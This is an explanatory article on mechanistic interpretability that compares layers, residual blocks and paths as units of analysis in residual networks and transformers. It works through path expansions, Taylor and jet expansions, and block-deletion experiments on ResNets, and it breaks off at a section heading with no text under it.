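# Choosing the unit of analysis for interpreting deep networks: layers, blocks or paths

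## What are the layers, blocks and paths of a network with skip connections?

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple functions. An image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers, each function turns one list into another, and the last list gives the answer, such as a label for the image or a probability for every word that could come next. Most of the functions contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each learned matrix or convolution (a small grid of weights that slides across an image) is a weight layer. A network is "deep" if it has many weight layers in sequence.

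Interpretability is the attempt to find out what deep networks learn and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the name mechanistic interpretability for the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this branch measure, remove and describe parts of a network, so they have to decide early what counts as a part. In a simple chain, the weight layers are the natural choice. But most modern networks have skip connections, which let a signal pass around each computation as well as through it, so there is more than one way to divide them into parts.

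### From a chain to a running sum

Researchers call a network without skip connections a plain network. With three functions it computes

y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))),

where y₀ is the input and y₃ the output. The only input to f₃ is the output of f₂, and the only input to f₂ is the output of f₁. If f₁ discards some detail of the image, no later function can recover it.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 20 and 56 weight layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The deeper network did worse even on the pictures it had trained on, which rules out overfitting as the cause. A 56-layer network could in principle match the 20-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find that solution or anything as good.

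The remedy was to make "pass it along untouched" the easy case. He and colleagues grouped the weight layers in twos or threes and added each group's input to its output:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

The skip connection carries yᵢ₋₁ unchanged past the group to the point of addition. The group and its skip connection form a residual block, so called because fᵢ has to supply only the residual, the difference between the block's input and its desired output. When the weights in fᵢ shrink to zero, the block outputs its input unchanged. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94 to 28.54 per cent, but lowered the error of the network with skip connections from 27.88 to 25.03 per cent.

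Substituting each block's equation into the next gives a sum:

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁).

The output is exactly the input plus one contribution from every block only if nothing acts on the running total between blocks. The 2015 design broke this condition by applying a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, after every addition. A few months later, the same team moved the ReLU inside fᵢ, so that it no longer acted on the running total (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*). The test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.61 to 6.37 per cent. When they halved the signal on every skip connection and kept the blocks at full strength, the 110-layer network's test error was above 20 per cent. Even in the later design, the condition does not hold everywhere, because two or three blocks in each image network change the size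 of the representation, and the skip connection there has to change it too.

### The residual stream of a language model

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has the same additive form. It cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and the model adds the result to the vector. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block) then works on each position separately, and the model adds that result as well:

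x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

This pair of steps is one transformer layer. After the last transformer layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the terms that most interpretability researchers now use. The running sum is the residual stream, and the vector that a block adds to it is the block's write. The stream does no processing of its own, and a write stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it. Modern transformers rescale, or normalise, the stream's vector at the entrance to each block, so the rescaling counts as part of the block's function and the stream itself remains a plain sum.

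A block in an image network contains two or three layers, whereas a layer in a language model contains two blocks. Usage varies even among people who study transformers. Elhage and colleagues apply "residual block" to the attention–MLP pair. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) divides each "block" into two "sub-layers", while *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a large language model, counts the attention part and the MLP part as one "layer" each. In both fields, a residual block can be defined as the smallest piece of a network that has its own skip connection. By that definition, a transformer layer is usually two residual blocks. The older language model GPT-J is an exception. As *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, its attention and MLP parts run side by side and the model sums their results afterwards, so each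 of its 28 transformer layers is a single residual block.

### Three drawings of one network

Suppose a network has three residual blocks and, for simplicity, its stream is a single number. Block 1 receives the input, 10, and adds 3. Block 2 receives 13 and adds −1. Block 3 receives 12 and adds 4, so the output is 16.

The usual drawing is the residual stack, a vertical line for the stream with the blocks hanging off it in order:

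y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀), y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁), y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂).

It matches the way the computer runs the network, one evaluation per block, and it makes the state of the stream at each depth easy to see: 10, 13, 12, 16. But it hides where the parts of that state came from. For example, we can't tell from the 12 that enters block 3 how much came from the input and how much from each earlier block.

The factorized view keeps those parts separate. Writing w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three writes,

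w₁ = f₁(y₀), w₂ = f₂(y₀ + w₁), w₃ = f₃(y₀ + w₁ + w₂), and y₃ = y₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

This picture leaves out the stream. Instead, a direct connection, or edge, runs from the input and from every block to every later block and to the output, ten edges in all. Block 3 receives 10 from the input, 3 from block 1 and −1 from block 2, and we can study each contribution separately. Elhage and colleagues do something similar with the weights. They multiply the matrix through which one block writes by the matrix through which a later block takes its input, and call the result the "virtual weights" between the two, however many blocks lie in between.

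An edge covers only one step. To follow influence all the way from input to output, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, substituted the equations into one another until only the input was left:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

They called the resulting tree the unraveled view; interpretability researchers also call it the treeified view. The symbol y₀ occurs eight times in the formula, and each occurrence is the start of one path to the output. A path is a choice, for every residual block, of going through it or past it. One path goes past all three blocks, three go through a single block, three go through two blocks, and one goes through them all. Each further block doubles the number, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. The price is repetition. Block 1 appears four times in the tree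 and block 2 twice, always with the same weights, and a computer that followed the drawing literally would evaluate seven functions where the stack needs three. The tree makes chains of influence easy to see, for instance that block 1 can affect the output through block 2 alone, through block 3 alone, through both, or directly. (Whether the output is also a sum of eight separate amounts, one for each path, is a harder matter, because f₃ acts on a total.)

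*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) presents the same three drawings for transformers and describes them as equivalent. All three give the same output for any input.

### Counting the units in real networks

The 110-layer network from 2015 starts with one convolution and ends with one matrix. The 108 convolutions between them are paired into 54 residual blocks, which give 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 million billion. Language models, by contrast, have more residual blocks than transformer layers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 32 transformer layers for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 126 for the one with 405 billion. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much interpretability work, has 12, according to *Prompt Geometry* (2026).

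| Network | "Layers" as usually quoted | Residual blocks | Edges in the factorized view | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (images) | 34 weight layers | 16 | 153 | 65,536 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 50 weight layers | 16 | 153 | 65,536 |
| ResNet-110 (images) | 110 weight layers | 54 | 1,540 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-2 small | 12 transformer layers | 24 | 325 | 16.8 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 transformer layers | 64 | 2,145 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
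| Llama 3 405B | 126 transformer layers | 252 | 32,131 | 7.2 × 10⁷⁵ |

ResNet-110's quoted depth is more than three times that of Llama 3 8B, but it has fewer residual blocks. Quoted depth also differs between the networks in the top two rows, where He and colleagues built the 50-layer network by replacing each two-layer block of the 34-layer network with a three-layer one. This added 16 weight layers but no paths.

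The counts also depend on how finely one divides the network. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output is exactly the sum of the heads' separate outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each attention block. If a path may go through any one of them or bypass them all, the same model has roughly 10¹⁷ paths instead of 16.8 million. A computer can handle the number of edges at any of these sizes, but the number of paths soon becomes too large, which is why Miller and colleagues left experiments on the treeified view out of their study.

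In the standard design, attention and MLP blocks take turns updating a single residual stream. *Prompt Geometry* describes this as the architecture of current frontier models, but not every leading model still uses it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that replace the simple skip connection with manifold-constrained hyper-connections. These models keep several streams side by side, four according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures. Each block takes a weighted mixture of the streams as its input and adds its output back to them in learned proportions, and another matrix mixes the streams between blocks. The skip path around a block therefore no longer carries the block's own input unchanged.

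Another recent design, attention residuals, keeps the writes separate instead of adding them into a common total. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which the input to each block is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier writes, with weights that the model computes as it runs. In the standard stream, every earlier write counts equally. The factorized view describes attention residuals almost literally, with an adjustable weight on every edge, while the view of the network as a stack with one shared stream no longer fits. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* combines the two designs, using ordinary sums inside groups of four transformer layers and weighted averages between groups.

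### Same function, different parts

Ablating a unit means removing its output, or replacing it with zero, an average or the value from another input, and then seeing how the network's answer changes. A large change is evidence that the network relied on the unit for that answer, while a small one suggests that the rest of the network could produce a similar answer without it.

The three drawings show the same intact network, but each allows a different ablation, and these can lead to different estimates of how much block 2 matters. In the residual stack, ablating block 2 removes its write of −1 from the stream, so block 3 now receives 13, the output loses the −1, and four of the eight paths are gone. In the factorized view, we can cut just the edge from block 2 to block 3. Block 3 again receives 13, but the −1 still reaches the output, and the cut breaks two paths. In the unraveled view,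 we can cut a single path, such as the one through all three blocks, and leave the other copies of those blocks unchanged.

The intact network computes the same function in every drawing, so comparing outputs can't show which drawing is right. What, then, could make layers, blocks or paths the better unit for explaining what a network does?

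## Is the output of a residual network the sum of its paths?

Paths would be a convenient unit of analysis if each one added its own contribution to the output. We could compute the contributions, rank them and explain an output by the few largest. This depends on whether each block, given a sum as input, returns the sum of its outputs for the individual terms.

Veit and colleagues reach their unraveled formula by working back from the last block. For three blocks, the output is y₂ + f₃(y₂). Replacing y₂ with y₁ + f₂(y₁) gives

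y₃ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁)),

and replacing y₁ with y₀ + f₁(y₀) gives the full formula, in which y₀ occurs once for each of the eight paths.

These steps work for any functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, so the output is always the input plus the writes. But this sum has only four terms for eight paths, because most occurrences of y₀ are inside brackets, where f₂ and f₃ act on totals such as y₀ + f₁(y₀). With n functions, there are n + 1 terms and 2ⁿ paths. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the number of paths in this formula as growing only linearly with depth.

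To get one term for each path, we would have to split f(a + b) into f(a) + f(b) wherever a block acts on a total. Linear functions allow this. If each block multiplies its input by a matrix, so that f₁(y) = A₁y and f₂(y) = A₂y, then

y₂ = (1 + A₂)(1 + A₁)y₀ = y₀ + A₁y₀ + A₂y₀ + A₂A₁y₀,

with one term for each of the four paths, and n blocks give 2ⁿ terms in the same way. Unfortunately, a stack of linear blocks can do no more than a single matrix. Useful blocks contain something nonlinear, such as a ReLU.

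### A network whose paths do not add up

A network with two blocks and a single number in its stream is enough to show the problem. Let the input be y₀ = 1, and let

f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = max(0, y − 2).

Block 1 writes 2, which brings the stream to 3. Block 2 writes 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is 4.

We can now compute the four paths separately. The path past both blocks gives 1, and the path through block 1 alone gives 2. The path through block 2 alone gives f₂(1) = 0, because 1 is below the threshold. The path through both gives f₂(f₁(1)) = f₂(2) = 0. The total is 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3, one less than the network's output.

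The missing 1 comes from block 2, which writes something only if its input exceeds 2. Neither the original 1 nor block 1's 2 exceeds that threshold, but their sum, 3, does. We could assign the missing 1 to the path through both blocks by defining its share as f₂(3) − f₂(1), as the inclusion–exclusion method does. But this share is the difference between block 2's outputs in two runs, not what the path computes by itself.

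The size of the error depends on the input. Up to y₀ = 2/3, block 2 outputs zero in all of these calculations and the path sum is correct. The error then grows, reaching 2 at y₀ = 2. It stays at 2 for larger inputs because the path sum subtracts the threshold twice and the network subtracts it only once. A path sum that is accurate on one set of inputs may therefore be wrong on another.

A transformer layer is the composition (1 + MLP) ∘ (1 + Att), which cannot be multiplied out to give 1 + Att + MLP + MLP ∘ Att. An MLP is not linear, so MLP ∘ (1 + Att) does not equal MLP + MLP ∘ Att. The usual notation makes this mistake easy to make. One interpretability researcher proposed such a "residual expansion" for transformers of any depth, suggesting that a circuit might be the sum of a few of its terms. A reader pointed out the error, the two agreed that the same objection applies to an attention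 block that follows an MLP, and the researcher withdrew the formula.

Even if the output is not a sum over paths, the unraveled view is useful because we can intervene on one path in the tree and see whether a behaviour depends on it. The three drawings that Miller and colleagues describe represent the same function, but that doesn't determine a separate contribution from each path.

### Attention with fixed patterns

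Some parts of a transformer are close to linear. An attention head first computes an attention pattern, a table of weights that sets how much each position takes from itself and from each earlier position. It then uses those weights to average the vectors at those positions, and multiplies the result by a matrix. These last two steps are linear in the stream, but the pattern is not, because the head computes it by taking products of pairs of stream vectors and applying a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

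Elhage and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, every head is a linear map. If the model has no MLP blocks, and we ignore normalisation for now, its output scores are then a linear function of the tokens.

Take a model with two attention blocks and no MLPs. Let t stand for the tokens, E for the embedding matrix and U for the matrix that turns the final stream into scores. Write h for a head in the first block and g for a head in the second, with both patterns fixed. Each block adds its heads' outputs to the stream, so the whole model is

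scores = U (1 + Σg) (1 + Σh) E t,

where the sums run over the heads in each block. Now we really can multiply out the brackets:

scores = UEt + Σ UhEt + Σ UgEt + ΣΣ UghEt.

With 12 heads in each block, this makes 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, one for each path.

The direct path, UEt, bypasses every head, so it moves no information between positions and can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A single-head term uses information from one earlier token to change the scores for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-block models largely copy, raising the score of a token that appeared earlier. A two-head term, UghEt, moves information twice. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two heads' patterns) and its own matrix.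 If both heads attend one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

In their two-block model, ablating the virtual heads made little difference to the quality of the predictions. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of blocks.

The expansion is exact, but it treats the attention patterns as fixed and leaves out how the model computed them. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the two-block model, it does this using the output of a first-block head that marks each position with the preceding token. The expansion shows the induction head's contribution as a single-head term from the second block, while the first-block head's role is hidden in the fixed pattern. Someone who ranked the terms by size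 would miss a component that the behaviour depends on.

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had already derived the same structure for attention-only networks of any depth. Each path contributes a product of attention patterns, which mixes positions, and a product of weight matrices, which acts on each position separately. The weight products are the same for every input, but the patterns depend on the whole input, so the paths interact through them. The number of paths through exactly l heads is the number of ways to choose l of the L blocks, times Hˡ for H heads per block. A network with 12 blocks of 12 heads has one path through no heads, 144 through one and 9,504 through two. The formula also helped them prove that, without skip connections or MLPs and under a bound on the weights, the vectors at all positions become identical extremely quickly as depth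 grows. With skip connections, one path always bypasses every block and preserves the differences between positions.

Normalisation complicates the sum because it divides the stream's vector by a measure of the vector's size, which depends on all the writes together. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable weight on every path that passes through it. The sum remains exact for a given input, but paths through different blocks become hard to compare. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) handles a two-layer transformer similarly, normalising each part of the stream with the mean and variance of the full stream so that the parts still add up. MLP writes enter the sum whole, without being split by their inputs.

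### Extending the sum to MLPs

Elhage and colleagues did not extend their analysis to MLPs because of the MLPs' activation function, GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth. This leaves out about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, which are in the MLPs.

With ReLU, we can hold the nonlinear part fixed, much as we did with the attention patterns. Each ReLU acts as a gate that either passes its input or blocks it, and once we know which gates are open, the rest of the network is linear. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) writes the output of a ReLU network without skip connections as a sum over paths from neuron to neuron. Each path contributes its input value times all the weights along it, or zero if any gate on it is closed. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 such paths. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural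 Networks* (2025) gives the version with biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results.

In the two-block example, the stream has the value 3 when it reaches block 2, so the gate is open and f₂(y) is y − 2. The path that skips both blocks contributes 1, the path through only block 1 contributes 2, the path through only block 2 contributes 1, and the path through both contributes 2. Block 2's constant adds −2, which brings the total to 4, the same as the network's output.

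These amounts describe a single run, though, and can mislead us about what would happen in another. The path through block 2 alone seems to contribute 1, but only because block 1 keeps the gate open. If we remove block 1, the stream reaches block 2 at 1, the gate closes and the contribution disappears.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, extend this kind of accounting to full transformers. They treat both attention patterns and MLP activations as weights that select among stored vectors. They record all these weights in one run, then pass credit for the answer backwards, dividing it at each step among the writes that produced each selection. The division is partly a convention, because the method splits each head's credit equally among the three routes by which earlier writes can influence it.

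The credit is nevertheless informative. Across models from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, a related score for the connections between components correlated well with the ranking of ablation effects within each transformer layer (0.72 to 0.96). But credit sometimes did not match causal importance. In one test, GPT-2 small read sentences about two people, such as Alice and Bob, and had to supply "Alice" as the name of the person Bob hands something to. Changing the names so that the task disappeared made heads known to matter for it appear much less often among the credited components. But the components in the first transformer layer kept almost the same credit whether or not the task was present.

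### Derivatives do split into paths

One quantity does split exactly over all 2ⁿ paths, even with nonlinear blocks, as long as they have derivatives at the points in question. It is the rate at which the output changes with the input. By the chain rule, the rate for two blocks is

(1 + f₂′(y₁)) (1 + f₁′(y₀)),

where f′ is the slope of f, or a matrix of slopes if the stream is a vector. In the example, block 1 has slope 2 and block 2 has slope 1 at the value it receives, so the rate is 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplied out, this is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2, one number for each path. If we raise the input from 1 to 1.1, the output does rise by 0.6, from 4 to 4.6.

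*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) uses this expansion for transformers. A small change v in the residual stream reaches the end of a transformer layer as v + Av + Mv + MAv, where A and M are the slopes of the attention block and the MLP. In order, the terms are the change that bypasses both blocks, the change that goes through attention only, the change that goes through the MLP only, and the change that goes through attention and then the MLP.

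Training adjusts the weights by following gradients, which are derivatives of the network's error, and these derivatives are sums over paths. When Veit and colleagues measure how much gradient travels along paths of different lengths, they measure parts of this sum. The path picture also helps to explain why halving every skip connection ruined the 110-layer network of He and colleagues. That network has 54 blocks, so the path that bypasses them all then carries only 2⁻⁵⁴ of its original gradient.

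Derivatives are less reliable for large changes, such as removing a block. In the example, removing block 1's write of 2 lowers the output from 4 to 1. Extrapolating from the derivative would give 0, since each unit of that write raises the output by 2 at the example's values. The actual drop is smaller because block 2's write reaches zero partway through the change and can't go lower.

### Expanding in powers of a small step

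We can also start from a network whose blocks change the stream only slightly. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every write by the same number λ, so that each block turns y into y + λf(y). Their Residual Expansion Theorem gives the final stream in powers of λ. For an encoded input z and n blocks,

final stream = z + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ fⱼ′(z) fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher.

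Two blocks are enough to see where this comes from. Block 1 writes λf₁(z), and block 2 then writes λf₂(z + λf₁(z)). If λ is small, the input to block 2 is close to z, and a Taylor expansion (which approximates a function near a point by its value and derivatives there) gives

f₂(z + λf₁(z)) = f₂(z) + λf₂′(z) f₁(z) + terms in λ² and higher.

Multiplying by λ and adding the rest of the stream gives the theorem for n = 2, and repeating this step extends it one block at a time.

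The zeroth-order term is the input. The first-order terms are the outputs of each block applied directly to the original input. In the theorem, the second-order term for blocks i and j is fⱼ′(z)fᵢ(z), the earlier block's output multiplied by the later block's derivative at the original input. This differs from the output of the path through both blocks, which would be fⱼ(fᵢ(z)).

The two can be quite different. Suppose z = 1, f₁(z) = 3 and f₂(y) = y². Then f₂(f₁(z)) is 9, while f₂′(z)f₁(z) is 2 × 3 = 6. With λ = 1, block 2 actually receives 4 and writes 16, which is 1 + 6 + 9. The 1 is the first-order term and the 6 is the second-order one. The 9 belongs to the third order, where it comes from the curvature of f₂. (That it equals f₂(f₁(z)) is an accident of squaring.)

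With more blocks, the third order also includes terms in which the writes of two earlier blocks jointly affect a later one. No single path contains such a term, since a path enters each block along only one route. So from the third order on, the expansion no longer matches the list of paths, even loosely. Dherin and Munn describe the higher orders as much harder to interpret because they involve all the higher derivatives of the blocks.

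The theorem's expansion fails on the earlier example, as the separate paths did. In that example, z = 1, f₁(1) = 2 and f₂(1) = 0. All derivatives of f₂ at 1 are also 0, because 1 lies on the flat part of the function. With λ = 1, the expansion therefore gives 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3, and further terms don't change that. A Taylor expansion at the input uses only values and derivatives there, so it can't account for a threshold further along. For λ up to 1/2, the stream never crosses the threshold and the expansion is correct.

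### Why the number of terms matters

At order k, the expansion has at least as many terms as there are ways to choose k blocks out of n. With 54 blocks, there are at least 54 terms at first order, 1,431 at second and 24,804 at third. Over all orders, there are at least 2ⁿ terms. If the terms are similar in size and don't cancel, the output grows enormously with depth. Dherin and Munn see this as the reason very deep networks have needed normalisation.

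Setting λ = 1/n prevents the growth. The n first-order terms become an average. There are about n²/2 second-order terms, each multiplied by 1/n². In general, the product of the number of terms at order k and their multiplier is about 1/k!, whatever the depth. With λ = 1/√n, that product is about n^(k/2)/k!, so the higher orders keep much more weight.

The simple block f(y) = y shows the worst case, because each block then multiplies the stream by 1 + λ. With n = 100 blocks, the output is 2¹⁰⁰ times the input for λ = 1, nearly 14,000 times for λ = 1/√n = 1/10, and about 2.7 times for λ = 1/n = 1/100. Real blocks usually amplify the stream less, because writes in unrelated directions partly cancel. The sum of n such writes grows roughly like √n, which would make λ = 1/√n about right.

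Dherin and Munn tested the scalings on CIFAR-10 with networks of up to 1,000 residual blocks, each containing two convolutions. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

| Scaling of the writes | Normalisation | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | yes | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| λ = 1 | no | 85.2 | did not train | did not train |
| λ = 1/n | no | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
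| λ = 1/√n | no | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Scaling clearly makes very deep networks trainable without normalisation. But 1/n, the scaling that best controls the expansion, is not the most accurate. At 1,000 blocks, its accuracy is more than five points below that of 1/√n. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much. If so, the terms that least resemble separate shallow networks improve accuracy.

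### Expanding around several points

A Taylor expansion at the input fails when the stream has moved too far from where it started. Chen, Xu and colleagues instead expand a block around several points at once, which they call centres. They use jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off at a chosen order and treated as functions.

Suppose block 2 receives a + b, where a is the embedding and b is block 1's write. We want one term that depends on a and another that depends on b. The method expands f₂ once around a and once around b, evaluates both expansions at the full input a + b, and takes a weighted average:

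f₂(a + b) = w₁ × (expansion around a) + w₂ × (expansion around b) + remainder,

with w₁ + w₂ = 1. At order zero, where each expansion is only the function's value at its centre, this is w₁f₂(a) + w₂f₂(b) plus the remainder. The embedding, block 1's write and the two new terms then make four parts of the stream, one for each path. In a language model the last step before the scores is a normalisation, which is not linear either, so the method expands that step too, with the four parts as centres. Repeating the procedure through L blocks gives 2ᴸ terms.

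For the example with thresholds, the centres are 1 and 2. Since f₂ is 0 at both, the order-zero terms for block 2 are 0 whatever the weights. The total is again 3, with a remainder of 1. Higher orders around the input, 1, don't help, for the reason given above. The method assumes smooth functions, but f₂ has no derivative at the other centre, 2, which is the corner of the ReLU. Centring on the actual stream value, 3, would give the right answer at once, but that value already combines both signals, so the result would not be a separate term for either.

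The logit lens, a common way of reading out a language model's predictions early, applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the stream partway through the model, as if the remaining blocks were absent. It is a special case of expanding the output step, with order zero and the partial stream as the only centre. The first-order version adds an estimate of how later writes change the scores. Chen and colleagues found that higher orders gave more meaningful readings than the logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the logit lens was known to work badly.

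The remainder is defined as whatever the other terms leave out, so the equation always holds. If the blocks are linear, the remainder vanishes once the expansion includes first derivatives. In general it doesn't vanish even at high orders, because the centres may be far from the real input. Chen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. The user chooses the centres, the order and the weights, so one network has many expansions, and the size of the remainder has to be checked for each one. In their tests on GPT models, the scores from some expansions pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's own, on average over 100 sentences.

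Individual terms can also be informative. The terms that skip all attention blocks depend only on the current token, so researchers can evaluate them for the entire vocabulary without any text. This showed that paths through one MLP of Llama 2 7B favour the word endings "-ing" and "-ity". Removing that MLP lowered the corresponding scores by 9.69 and 11.93. For four attention heads of OLMo-7B, the scores also fell, as expected from the terms, but only by between 0.0001 and 0.157.

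### Does the theorem verify the ensemble view?

Veit and colleagues proposed that the paths of a residual network behave like the members of an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. Dherin and Munn claim too much when they write that their formula "verifies" this view and proves that adding depth is mathematically equivalent to enlarging the ensemble.

The first-order part of the formula describes an ensemble. It is the sum of n functions, each of which takes the same input and uses one block, so adding a block adds another member to the ensemble. If the writes are small enough, this part accounts for nearly all of the change the blocks make, and the theorem gives the ensemble view a precise meaning.

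Ordinary residual networks have λ = 1, however, so a remainder "in λ³ and higher" need not be small. Normalisation may help by keeping each write small compared with the stream it joins, but this has to be measured in trained networks. The proof also relies on derivatives that ReLU lacks at zero, although the networks in the experiments use ReLU. Beyond first order, the members of the ensemble are no longer the shallow networks that Veit and colleagues had in mind. A term like fⱼ′(z)fᵢ(z) describes how one block modifies another's effect, and separate models in an ensemble don't depend on each other in this way. Dherin and Munn also call the ensemble analogy inexact, but their reason is that the paths share weights.

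Being able to write a network as a sum of many terms is weak evidence that it works like an ensemble, because any sufficiently smooth function has a Taylor expansion, including a plain network with no skip connections. The distinguishing property of an ensemble is that its members still work when some of the others are removed. The theorem doesn't establish whether the paths of a trained network have this property, but we can test for it by deleting blocks and measuring the error.

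## Do residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks?

In 2016, Veit and colleagues tested the ensemble view by deleting and rearranging blocks without retraining, and by measuring how much of the gradient travels along paths of each length. They found that trained residual networks tolerate considerable damage and that most of the gradient travels along short paths. It's much less clear that this makes them ensembles of shallow networks, because simpler explanations account for most of the results.

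### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues mainly tested a network with 110 weight layers (54 residual blocks), which they trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, a plain convolutional network. They gave every layer of the VGG network 128 channels so that they could remove any layer and still connect its neighbours.

For most of the 54 blocks, removing the block's write made no noticeable difference to the error. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which reduce the resolution of the representation, but even there the error rose only modestly. In the VGG network, deleting any single layer raised the error to chance level, about 90 per cent with ten classes. A residual network with 200 weight layers and 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, was as resilient as the 54-block network, though its downsampling blocks mattered more.

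Veit and colleagues explained the contrast by counting paths. Half of all paths go through any given block, so deleting it leaves the other half intact, whereas a VGG network has only one path and deleting any layer breaks it. But the shared stream would explain the contrast just as well. After a deletion in the VGG network, the next layer receives the output of a layer it was never trained to follow, while in the residual network the next block receives the usual stream without the deleted block's output.

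Next, they deleted several blocks at random. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, as it would in an ensemble that was losing members. After ten deletions it was around 20 per cent, about three times that of the intact network, and after 20 the loss of accuracy was severe. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths. (The paper gives this as roughly a millionth of the original number, but it is 1/1,024, or about a thousandth.)

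In the last of these experiments, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, excluding the downsampling blocks. This created paths that the network never used in training, some with late blocks ahead of early ones. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when the original order is intact. The error again rose smoothly as the disorder grew.

### Most of the gradient takes short paths

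The number of paths through exactly k of the 54 blocks is the number of ways to choose k blocks from 54. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution centred on 27, and more than 95 per cent of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. If every path mattered equally, the typical path would be about half as deep as the network.

To see which path lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues ran batches of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through k randomly chosen blocks and past all the others, so that it followed a single path. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length and recorded the size of the gradient at the input, which fell roughly exponentially with k.

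They then multiplied the average gradient for each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 weight layers), which make up only 0.45 per cent of the paths. They called these the effective paths.

A simple model reproduces this range. Suppose each block on a path multiplies the gradient by a constant r. The paths of length k together then carry an amount proportional to

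C(54, k) rᵏ,

where C(54, k) is the number of paths of length k. This is another binomial distribution, now centred on 54 × r/(1 + r) blocks. With r = 0.26, the centre is at 11 and nearly all of the gradient lies between 5 and 17.

Both the model and the original calculation add the sizes of the gradients, although gradients are vectors and can partly cancel. If the gradients along different paths pointed in unrelated directions, the size of the sum over N paths would grow like √N, and the centre of the range would fall to about 3 blocks. The exact range is therefore uncertain, but this correction would make the dominant paths even shorter.

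As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch. This centred the path lengths during training on 11.5, close to the lengths of the effective paths. The test error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that training doesn't need the long paths.

However, dropping blocks at random can improve a network for other reasons. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced this as a training method, with the full network used for testing, and it reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 6.41 to 5.25 per cent. In a more extreme setting, where the last block took part in only a fifth of the updates, the error equalled that of ordinary training. A similar benefit in the 23-block experiment could have hidden any harm from losing the long paths. That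 experiment also trained all 54 blocks, because each batch used a different selection, so the result doesn't imply that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well.

Veit and colleagues also deleted single blocks from a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more resilient than an ordinary one. They believed this was because the paths of ordinary networks are already largely independent. Deleting one block may also be too mild a test to reveal much difference.

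### How many paths survive a deletion?

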